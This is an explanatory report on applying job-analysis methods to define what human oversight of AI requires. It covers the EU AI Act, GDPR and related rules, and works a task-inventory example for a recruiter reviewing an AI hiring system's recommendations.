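# Using job analysis to specify what human oversight of AI requires

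## What is job analysis, and what would it study in AI oversight?

Job analysis is the systematic study of what a job consists of and what it requires of the worker. Industrial-organizational psychologists developed its methods over the past century, and employers use the results to hire, train, pay and appraise staff. Human oversight of AI, in which a person watches what an AI system does and steps in when it goes wrong, is a much newer kind of work. Lawmakers have begun to require overseers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that humans can oversee them effectively.

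An organisation may name someone as its AI overseer and still not know what that person does in a working hour: how many outputs she reads, what she checks them against, what would lead her to reject one, or whether a rejection changes anything. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard but usually leave open what it should consist of. Job analysts work out these details for ordinary jobs. If their methods carry over to oversight, they should also be able to tell when an overseer's role exists only on paper.

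### From tasks to requirements

*Job/Task/Work Analysis/Competency Modeling and Classification* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), uses a shop's sales clerk as its example. The clerk helps customers find goods, answers their questions, works the till and bags what they buy. Work-oriented methods list tasks like these. Worker-oriented methods describe the qualities of a good clerk, who is friendly, reliable and attentive to detail, and can learn what the shop stocks. Psychologists call these qualities KSAOs, for knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics. The analyst gets the information from job holders, supervisors, documents and sometimes customers, by survey, interview or direct observation. The analysis usually produces a job description, which sets out duties, equipment and working conditions, and a job specification,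 which sets out the KSAOs, often as minimum qualifications or licences.

An analyst can observe tasks but has to infer the KSAOs from them, and further inferences follow, as Sanchez and Levine (2001) describe in the *Handbook of Industrial, Work and Organizational Psychology*. Suppose a clerk at a benefits office reviews refusals drafted by an AI system. One of her tasks is to compare the system's stated reason for a refusal with the documents in the claimant's file. From that task, the analyst infers that she needs to know the eligibility rules and notice discrepancies in long documents. The office can use those KSAOs to choose a hiring test or design a training course. The performance standard comes directly from the task and measures the share of refusals unsupported by the file that she catches.

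Staffing estimates use the same task data. If an analyst knows how often a task arises and how long it takes, a queueing model gives the number of people needed. *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?* (Schwindt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates made with guesses for those inputs. One researcher took Waymo's figure of one intervention every 17,847 kilometres, assumed one to ten minutes per request, and concluded that fewer than 400 control-centre staff could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers. Two companies in the industry assume one employee for every ten vehicles. Schwindt and colleagues could not check either figure against working supervisors because the control centres did not exist yet.

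American courts have made employers defend these inferences. In one case that Sanchez and Levine describe, the city of Dallas required firefighter applicants to climb a six-foot fence within a set time, and a larger share of women than of men failed. When the court asked what the fence had to do with the job, the city produced a job analysis showing that the average fence in Dallas was six feet high and that firefighters often had to climb fences. A company that requires its AI reviewers to hold a machine-learning certificate should likewise be able to show how the certificate relates to their work.

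It is less certain how much a careful job analysis improves the decisions based on it. In a 1980 experiment, Levine, Ash and Bennett gave personnel specialists job descriptions from different analysis methods, and the specialists wrote very similar selection exams from all of them. Sanchez and Levine suspect that detail is of little use without rules for turning it into decisions, and they expect it to help more in training design. But they also say that researchers mostly study the immediate results of a job analysis, such as the content of a training course, and rarely study how well people later perform. In AI oversight, the eventual result is a harm that did not happen, which is even harder to observe.

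Analysts also have to choose between describing a job from scratch and starting from a standard vocabulary. Whetzel, Paullin and Dahlke, in *Job Analysis*, call the first approach inductive and the second deductive. The main standard vocabulary in the United States is O\*NET, the Labor Department's database of nearly 1,000 occupations. Dorsey and Oppler, writing for the OECD, count more than 20,000 occupation-specific tasks in it, along with 52 abilities, 35 skills and 33 knowledge areas that apply across all occupations. They describe a trade-off in which more detailed information about one occupation carries over less to others.

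General ability scales would let an analyst compare the benefits reviewer with an air traffic controller, but they would not record that the reviewer has to recognise a forged payslip. Job-specific detail is also useful because raters can assign ability levels to a job title even if the person holding it does no work. A profile of abilities is therefore weak evidence that any oversight takes place.

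The methods have changed along with the work. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, pioneers of the field according to SIOP's *History of Industrial-Organizational Psychology*, filmed workers in the early twentieth century to study their movements. Governments wanted job information to place the unemployed and compile statistics. The US Employment Service published its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1939, and the International Labour Organization followed with an international classification in 1958. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the court rulings under it required American employers to show that their hiring tests related to the job, and federal guidelines in 1978 called for job analysis to identify the important work behaviours. O\*NET later replaced the *Dictionary*. By the 1990s fixed job boundaries were blurring in many workplaces, and Sanchez and Levine argued for the term "work analysis"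 because the job was no longer always the best unit to study.

That last change suits oversight well, because oversight is often part of another job. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans also oversees the tool when she corrects its report, but her job title refers only to radiology.

### What counts as human oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for some task. By "deliberate" they mean that somebody has to assign the work, train the person and give the role a place in the organisation. Overseers monitor the system by comparing its behaviour and outputs over time with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. They can intervene by correcting one output, escalating a case, halting the system or having it retrained. Gaube and colleagues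 consider oversight effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe.

Overseers can achieve that in different ways, which make for quite different jobs. In a handover, the human takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, so she needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation whenever that happens. In error detection, she looks for bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Her success depends on her expertise and on whether the errors are detectable at all. The most demanding job is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which the overseer corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones unchanged so reliably that the human and system together do better than either would alone.

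Researchers disagree about which tasks count as human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat monitoring system performance as an extra duty that an overseer may have, separate from oversight itself. Gaube and colleagues consider a technician who watches for declining accuracy over many cases to be doing oversight. An analyst would produce a different task list under each view. Starting with the broader view seems safer, because it is easier to remove a task from a list than to notice that it is missing.

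Sterz and colleagues also ask what has to be true of an overseer for the oversight to work. They give four conditions:

- *Causal power.* The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button provides this only if it works. Sterz and colleagues call a dead button a "pseudo-option", and they say the same of a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does.
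- *Epistemic access.* The overseer knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- *Self-control.* The overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can destroy this, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A hiring manager who must also guard against unfairness in an AI screening tool may be torn, if the only remedy is to interview candidates who look weaker on paper.

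They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions to a degree that suits the context. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An overseer who never had the power to stop the system is therefore not to blame for failing to stop it, although Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes shift the blame onto such people.

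The conditions belong in different parts of a job analysis. Much of epistemic access is knowledge, which an employer can select or train for, as they can for some of what underlies fitting intentions. Self-control depends partly on the person and partly on how dull or tiring the work is. Causal power comes from the job itself. Hiring tests and training cannot give a reviewer a working stop button, so the analyst has to record causal power in the description of the work, under authority, tools, time and what happens after she presses the button. An analyst who skipped that description and looked only at worker qualities could conclude that a role was well staffed even though the person in it had no power to stop the system.

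### Nominal and effective oversight

Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe than it would be without the overseer. Oversight is nominal if someone is assigned to the role but makes little or no difference to what the AI system does. An analyst can inspect the four conditions in advance, but the overseer's effect on harm has to be measured, and a role that appears to meet the conditions might still not reduce harm.

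An overseer can be busy without being effective. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. The researchers therefore distinguish effective oversight from perceived oversight (how well people think they are doing) and behavioural oversight (what they do). A job analysis would need to record which defects each check can reveal, as well as which checks overseers perform.

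Task analysis has been used before to compare a mandate with what workers actually do. Sanchez and Levine describe how the Basque government, when creating its own police force, surveyed residents about their security needs and then used task analysis to check whether officers spent their time on those needs. The same comparison would identify an overseer who spends no time overseeing, but it would miss the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, who spent plenty of time on oversight.

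### Reviewers, incident responders and evaluators

Three roles cover most of this work. A reviewer judges individual outputs, before they take effect or soon after. For example, a radiologist checks an AI tool's warning of a brain haemorrhage before she signs the report. An incident responder acts when something has gone wrong or seems about to. An engineer might be alerted at night that a shop's chatbot is promising refunds the shop does not give, and have to decide whether to switch it off. An evaluator tests a system and reports what it does, usually before release. She might spend a week trying to make a new customer-service model reveal other customers' addresses.

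The evaluator is a borderline case under the usual definition of human oversight. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the term, in its narrower sense, refers to people who oversee a system while it runs. But if somebody acts on an evaluator's findings, they can keep a dangerous system out of use, which is about as strong as an intervention can be. If nobody does, she has no more effect than the reviewer whose stop button doesn't work. One person may hold several of these roles, or a team may split one of them. In the same paper's medical example, one overseer tracks the system's technical functioning in aggregate while clinicians judge the individual outputs.

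### Published work on these roles

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a full job analysis of any of the three, meaning one that lists the tasks, has people who know the job rate them, and derives the KSAOs from the result.

For evaluators, the nearest thing to a job analysis is the US Defense Department (DoD) work role *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, one of 74 roles in DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework*. The role lists two dozen core tasks, such as developing test plans and testing AI tools against adversarial attacks, and a larger number of knowledge, skill and ability requirements. The published role doesn't rate how often each task occurs or how much it matters, and it doesn't link tasks to skills, so a reader cannot tell why the specialist needs any given item. The specialist reports deficiencies and makes recommendations, but none of the listed tasks is to hold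 a system back.

Certification bodies have similar outlines for related jobs. IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge* sets out competencies for people who work in AI governance, and ISACA examines AI security managers on three "job practice" domains, with incident response as one topic among several. These outlines define exams and are not studies of what an overseer does on shift.

Transport researchers have come closer to the formal methods. Goerke (2024), at the German Aerospace Center, applied a standard set of ability rating scales to the job of remote train operator. Perceptual, cognitive and social abilities received higher ratings than psychomotor ones. Schwindt and colleagues sorted the tasks of people who will supervise automated vehicles under German law into seven categories. They divided these tasks between two jobs, a dispatcher who watches the fleet and a teleoperator who takes control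 of a vehicle. They relied on the literature and an expert workshop because they had nobody to observe. *Analyzing the remote operation task to support highly automated vehicles* (2024) proposes core task analysis for what it calls a new profession. This method starts from the demands that the operating environment makes on the worker. Forecasts of this kind are a recognised way to analyse jobs that do not exist yet, but Sanchez and Levine caution that somebody has to check them later against the real job.

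Other researchers have begun to study people who already oversee AI, but they have not produced a job analysis. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) is a qualitative study of software developers who supervise coding agents. It criticizes most earlier work for being either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses workshops and work design theory to explore how a user interface can support the four conditions. The longest study of the work itself is Faas and Baum's *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive, had little contact with students or one another, and had trouble telling what effect their interventions had.

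## What do laws and standards already require of the person who oversees?

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal description of an overseer's job, divided between the duties of two organisations. Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it "are enabled" to do five things. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose and equip those people. When a benefits office buys software that drafts refusals, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer. Neither article places a duty on the clerk who reviews the refusals, so an analyst has to work out her job from what the two organisations must do for her.

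Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both to December 2027 at the earliest.

### The five clauses of Article 14(4)

The table restates each clause as a task for the benefits clerk and lists the knowledge and powers the task would require. The clauses are general, so the details about benefits work are inferences that an analyst would have to check with people who do the job.

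| Clause | Task | Knowledge | Powers and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | Compare this month's refusals with the eligibility rules and with earlier months, to detect unusual patterns | Which kinds of claim the system handles badly | Access to results across many claims; someone to report anomalies to |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | None that anyone could observe | That people tend to over-rely on automated output | None stated |
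| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Read the system's stated reason and score, and work out what they imply for the claim | What the score measures and what it leaves out | Interpretation tools |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject an unsupported refusal and record a different decision | What makes a refusal unsupported | Authority over the decision, before and after it takes effect |
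| (e) Intervene, or stop the system | Halt the system when it produces faulty refusals | Which signs justify a halt | A working stop control and permission to use it |

Clause (b) is the hardest to convert into a task because awareness is a state of mind. A clerk could recite the definition of automation bias and still approve every refusal in front of her. An analyst would look for something she does differently because she is aware of the bias, such as reading the claimant's file before she opens the system's recommendation. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) suggests that providers could build in a "forced error mode" that tests how far users trust the system. That would give clause (b) a measurable task, which is to catch the planted errors.

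Clause (d) includes several powers that an office could grant separately. The clerk can disregard a draft refusal on her own judgment, but to reverse a refusal that has already stopped someone's payments, she may need access to the payment system and a supervisor's signature. If the office lets her edit drafts but not reinstate payments, she can't correct an error she notices after the payments have stopped.

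Clause (e) requires the system to come to a halt "in a safe state", but it isn't obvious what a safe state is for a benefits system. If the clerk stops the software and nobody processes claims by hand, claimants go unpaid. The analyst therefore also has to describe the fallback work, including who does it and how long they could keep it up.

All five clauses apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore argue that a clerk who reviews single claims needs no stop button if her supervisor has one. That seems reasonable, as long as the supervisor's job includes pressing it and the supervisor sees enough of the output to know when to do so.

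Clauses (a) and (c) correspond to epistemic access in the scheme of Sterz and colleagues, clauses (d) and (e) correspond to causal power, and clause (b) relates to self-control. No clause corresponds to fitting intentions. Article 14(2) says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but an employer could comply with every clause in the table and still pay the clerk by the number of files she closes.

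### Competence, training, authority and support

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training concern the clerk's KSAOs, while authority is a feature of the job. The article does not define support, which could mean time, software, or a specialist the clerk can phone about a suspicious payslip.

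Article 26(2) requires the overseer to have the "necessary" competence. Nobody can judge which competence is necessary without knowing the tasks, so a deployer that takes the article seriously has to do something close to a job analysis, although the Act never mentions one. According to an IAPP article, compliance teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show who the overseer is and whom she reports to, but it doesn't list her tasks, so it gives no basis for deciding whether her competence is sufficient.

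Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. This is reasonable because the office knows how many claims arrive each week and the software company does not. But it means neither organisation has to limit the clerk's workload.

Article 26(5) also requires the deployer, as an organisation, to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and in a benefits office that is probably the clerk. The Act doesn't require that she be able to suspend the system, or that anyone respond when she reports a pattern of bad refusals.

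### The two-person check

Article 14(5) contains the only staffing number in either article. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. AESIA lists border control as a common use of biometric identification, so the exception could cover a large share of cases.

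How much the second person adds depends on how "separately" is interpreted. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm a given false match only one time in a hundred. If the second checker can see the first one's answer, or if both defer to the same high similarity score, the figure could be close to one in ten. A second check also increases the number of true matches rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects one true match in ten, two independent checkers will together reject 19 in a hundred, because both must confirm a match. An analyst would therefore want to know what each checker sees and in what order, which Article 14(5) does not specify.

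### Human involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Where a contract or consent exception permits such a decision, they can demand human intervention. Article 22 generally does not apply when a human takes part in the decision from the start, which gives organisations a reason to appoint a reviewer even if she does nothing.

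European regulators tried to close this gap in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under them, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, said in its 2023 guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. A reviewer's job title alone would not be enough, because the regulator also warned that decisions may count as solely automated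 if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, completed in September 2025, come closest to a job specification. They define human involvement as requiring a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The rules do not apply to decisions for which a business has a reviewer who fits this description. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

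All of these regimes thus require the reviewer to have authority, at least when the GDPR is read with the regulators' guidance. They also require knowledge, which California describes most precisely. None sets a minimum time for a review. A reviewer cannot consider all the relevant data in ten seconds, so the requirements imply some amount of time, but an employer has to work out how much.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

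The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *TechDispatch #2/2025* in September 2025. It discusses twelve common but mistaken assumptions about human oversight and explicitly offers no legal interpretation. Two concern the technology: that systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected, and that they will hand over to a human in unusual cases. Three concern the overseers, who are assumed to know what to do, be able to do it, and have appropriate intentions.

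The other seven assumptions concern how people and systems interact. People assume that automation leaves human judgment unaffected, that a decision is no longer automated once a human supervises it, and that the human has the authority to decide. They also assume that a human and a machine work better together than apart, that the human has the means to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system.

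Several of these assumptions would let a deployer wrongly believe it had met the legal requirements. Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisors had formal power to override the results. According to the EDPS, the advisors had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Interviews with the advisors would have shown that they had very little of the authority the rules gave them.

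Clause (c) of Article 14(4) refers to interpretation tools, and it has a similar weakness because a provider could supply such a tool and make errors harder to catch. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of machine-learning recommendations. The clinicians chose less accurately when a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily readable explanation.

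On intentions, EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. More training in how the system worked would probably not have helped much, because the targets rewarded skipping review.

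The EDPS picked most of its cases because oversight had failed in them, so they cannot show how often oversight fails. They are more useful to an analyst as a list of things to ask about.

### What a job analyst would find missing

The legal texts contain almost no quantities. Suppose two benefits offices buy the same system and give their clerks the same training and the same power to override it. In a working day of seven and a half hours, a clerk in the first office reviews 40 draft refusals, at about eleven minutes each, while a clerk in the second reviews 400, at a little over a minute each. Both offices could produce the same documents to show that they comply with Article 26(2). The second would have trouble showing that its clerk can oversee the system "effectively", as Article 14(1) requires, but neither article gives a caseload or a time per case at which oversight stops being effective.

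There is no performance standard for the overseer either. If three per cent of the system's draft refusals are wrong, the busier clerk sees twelve wrong ones a day. The Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy, so the office could estimate that number. But the office does not have to estimate how many of the twelve she catches or how many correct refusals she overturns, and it has no threshold to compare the results with. The articles also do not specify how long she may do this work without a break or what happens to her if she overrides the system and is wrong.

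A single number for all overseers would not make sense. Article 14(3) requires measures proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Even within one context, the time needed varies. EDPS points out that an operator needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. Numbers like these have to come from the workplace, but nothing in Articles 14 or 26 obliges the deployer to work them out. A deployer that never does so can't easily tell whether its oversight is nominal.

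Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. If the logs record when a clerk opened and closed each case, an analyst could use them to calculate her caseload and estimate her time per case without asking her.

### Can anyone test for compliance?

In their position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments, and they see serious problems with both approaches. The paper reports no data of its own.

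An auditor with a checklist would confirm, for example, that somebody has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust AI outputs too much, that she has had adequate training, and that a stop button exists. This check takes little effort, but every item could be true even if the overseer catches no errors. It is also unclear where the list should end, since items could be added indefinitely. Langer and colleagues mention specific skills and maximum durations for oversight tasks as possible additions.

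In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions they should have. This measures effectiveness directly, but it takes money and people trained in user studies, and a result from a hospital may not carry over to a bank. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiment, for instance after each software update or staff change. Some outputs have no agreed correct answer. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so researchers may disagree about which hiring recommendations an overseer should have rejected.

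Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an experiment, run where the checklist result isn't clear enough. But a nominal oversight role may well tick every box, so the result would be very clear and no experiment would follow. It would be safer to run the experiment when the stakes of the decision are high or the logs show a suspicious pattern. A job analysis could also reduce the work the experiment takes by identifying the few tasks on which preventing harm depends and the errors worth inserting deliberately.

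They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always justify its oversight afterwards as the best possible option. A task list and a performance standard written before the system goes live would make such a justification harder.

### Duties and standards in December 2026

Under the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use in employment. The articles will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. For these products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where other EU legislation gives equal or higher protection.

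The European Union also gives existing systems a grace period. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a CV-sorting system before the deadline, for example, can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Well into the 2030s, some recruiters could therefore be using systems that nobody had to design for oversight.

The AI Act's closest duty to oversight today is Article 4, on AI literacy, which the omnibus weakened. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. For now, an employer in the EU will find more in the GDPR about what the law requires of a reviewer.

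The legislators gave missing standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, including the one on human oversight. A parallel project at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO/IEC 42105, was at the committee-draft stage when Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025.

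DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the European draft prEN 18229-3, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. The table of contents lists clauses on several matters that the Act leaves open, including the reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, the review of oversight assignments, and testing for automation bias. It separates retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, which an analyst would also treat as different jobs. For biometric identification, it lists clauses on the reviewers' independence and competency. However, DIN says the document is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a benefits office that buys its software would still have to decide how many refusals one clerk can review in a day.

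## How would an analyst write down the job of a person who reviews AI decisions?

Suppose a bank uses an AI system that recommends shortlisting or rejecting each job applicant, and a recruiter reviews every recommendation before the bank acts on it. The bank's policy names her as the overseer but doesn't specify what she should check, how long a review should take or how many she can do in a day. An analyst could work these out with a task inventory, a list of task statements that people who know the job then rate. The bank and all the numbers about it are illustrative.

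The *Delegated Examining Operations Handbook* (2019) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees US federal hiring, describes one version of the procedure in full. An analyst who follows the handbook collects information about the job, lists the tasks and has subject-matter experts rate them. The analyst then does the same for the worker's competencies and links the tasks to the competencies. OPM's *Six Steps to Conducting a Job Analysis* defines competencies so broadly that the term means the same as KSAOs.

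### Documents, observation and interviews

The analyst begins with documents, for which OPM suggests position descriptions, performance standards and earlier studies of the occupation. OPM's *Job Analysis Template* uses a recruitment specialist as its example, and one of the ten tasks it lists is to rank candidates and refer the best ones for selection. At the bank, the AI system now does the ranking, so an analyst who copied that task would list work the recruiter no longer does and leave out the checking she is supposed to do instead.

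For an oversight job, the analyst should also read the vendor's instructions, the bank's oversight policy, the recruiter's performance targets and any complaints from applicants. These can conflict. For example, the policy might let the recruiter override any recommendation while her targets reward her for filling vacancies quickly. The analyst can't tell from the documents which one she follows, but will know to ask about it.

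Where the recruiter enters the process also matters. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage pipeline. Software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numerical form, scores each applicant against the job, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. Human resources staff then make the final decision. Extraction is difficult because CV layouts vary so much, and mistakes there can affect the score. The bank's recruiter also sees the rejections, but if recruiters see only the shortlist, a human may never review an applicant whose CV the software misread.

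The vendor's instructions may give the employer little information about how the system fails. Vendors often build on another company's language model, and Punzi and colleagues warn that these vendors may be unable to get the technical information they need from that company. The analyst would then have to collect examples of typical errors from the recruiters or by testing the system on old applications.

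Next, the analyst watches experienced recruiters and times them. Over 40 careful reviews, the average is 6 minutes:

- 2 minutes to read the CV against the job requirements
- 1.5 minutes to compare the CV with the system's summary of it
- 1 minute to read the recommendation and the reasons for it
- 1 minute to decide
- 0.5 minutes to record the decision

The analyst wants to know how long a careful review takes, not how long reviews usually take, so it isn't a problem that people may work more carefully when someone is watching.

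Observation misses some of the job. The National Academies' *The Development of Job Performance Measures*, a chapter about a project to measure performance in US military jobs, warns that workers may perform some critical tasks so rarely that an observer never sees them. Other tasks, such as complex troubleshooting, happen largely in the worker's head. An analyst could sit with the recruiters for three weeks without seeing anyone stop the system. The analyst therefore also has to interview the recruiters, asking what they would do if half of that day's rejections looked wrong, whom they would call, and whether they have ever tried the control that suspends the system.

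### Eight task statements

The National Academies chapter defines a task as a unit of work with a goal and a recognisable beginning and end. The worker starts on a cue and finishes when she reaches the goal. Analysts write each task as a sentence with an action verb and an object. For an overseer, it helps to add how and why she does the task.

How finely to divide the work is a matter of judgment. The US Air Force's questionnaire for jet engine mechanics had 559 items about tasks. A recruiter's review work needs far fewer, but a single statement such as "review AI recommendations" would be too broad, because a recruiter who approved every recommendation unread could honestly say that she does it. The analyst at the bank ends up with eight:

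1. Compare the applicant's CV with the written job requirements, before opening the AI recommendation, to judge whether the applicant qualifies.
2. Compare the system's summary with the original CV, to find qualifications that the software missed or misread.
3. Confirm a ranking in the applicant-tracking software, to send the shortlist to the hiring manager.
4. Change an unsupported recommendation in the tracking software, with a written reason, to prevent a wrongful rejection or shortlisting.
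5. Refer a borderline application to the hiring manager, with a note on the conflicting evidence, to get a decision from someone who knows the vacancy.
6. Compare rejection rates for different groups of applicants in the weekly report, to detect patterns that no single CV would reveal.
7. Report repeated errors to the technician who maintains the system, with examples, to have the cause corrected.
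8. Stop the system, using the suspend control, to prevent further wrongful decisions when its errors are widespread.

Only task 3 is needed to keep applications moving, so a recruiter could skip the other seven and the bank would still fill its vacancies. The inventory therefore has to list confirming and checking separately, even though both may happen on the same screen within a few seconds.

### Rating the tasks

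Penn State World Campus' *Task-Oriented Job Analytic Techniques in More Detail* explains that in the task inventory approach, one group of subject-matter experts writes the task statements. A separate group ticks those that describe their own job and rates each one they tick. A bank with three recruiters doesn't have enough people for two groups, so it might have to borrow raters (say, ten) from other employers that use the same system.

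OPM's worksheet has two scales for tasks. Importance runs from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). Frequency runs from 1 (every few months to yearly) through 3 (every few days to weekly) to 5 (hourly to many times each hour). On both, 0 means the rater doesn't perform the task. Analysts can replace the frequency scale with another OPM scale, which measures how much time a task takes compared with the worker's other tasks. Many analysts also add a consequence scale for how much harm would follow if the worker did the task badly or not at all.

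The table gives the raters' average scores for the eight tasks, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | Frequency | Importance | Consequence | Frequency × consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare CV with requirements | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 2. Compare summary with CV | 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 3. Confirm a ranking | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 4. Change a recommendation | 4 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 5. Refer a borderline case | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
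| 6. Compare rejection rates | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 7. Report repeated errors | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8. Stop the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To decide which tasks are critical, OPM first removes any task that at least half of the raters marked as not performed. It then averages the nonzero ratings for each remaining task and recommends keeping those that score 3.0 or more on both importance and frequency. *Sample Job Analysis Worksheets*, from the federal hiring service USA Staffing, uses the same score cutoffs but requires at least 67% of raters to perform the task.

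How an analyst treats zeros matters a good deal in oversight jobs. Suppose four of ten recruiters never change a recommendation, and the other six rate that task 5 for importance. OPM's rule keeps the task with an average of 5.0, because the average excludes the four who never do it. USA Staffing's rule drops the task because only 60% perform it. Either rule is a sensible way to shorten a task list for most jobs. For an oversight job, an analyst should report how many people never perform the task, because a required task that 40% of overseers never perform is a sign that the role may be partly nominal.

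It is only a sign, though, because the four may never have met a recommendation that needed changing, or their manager may have told them not to change any. The analyst can tell these cases apart by asking each recruiter when she last did the task and whether she could do it today. Ratings have other weaknesses, including people's tendency to exaggerate the importance of their own work.

### How a cutoff can drop the most important task

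Some analysts multiply frequency by consequence to get a single score for each task. With a cutoff of 8, "confirm a ranking" passes (5 × 2 = 10), although a mistake there usually just puts the shortlist in a slightly wrong order, and the hiring manager still reads it. "Stop the system" (1 × 5 = 5) is the only one of the eight tasks that fails, even though it is the only one with the highest possible consequence rating.

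OPM's rule gives no better result. It drops the task of stopping the system, whatever its importance rating, because the task scores 1 on frequency and the cutoff is 3.0. It also drops reporting repeated errors, which scores 2 on frequency. The recruiter would still deal with individual applications and look at a weekly report, but couldn't do anything about a fault in the system.

Multiplying the ratings is also hard to justify mathematically. A task the recruiter does every hour occurs more than a thousand times as often as one she does annually, yet the scale rates it as only five times as frequent. The consequence scale compresses differences too. A poorly ordered shortlist affects a handful of people, while a faulty system could turn away qualified applicants for weeks. An analyst therefore can't use the scores of 10 and 5 to compare amounts of harm.

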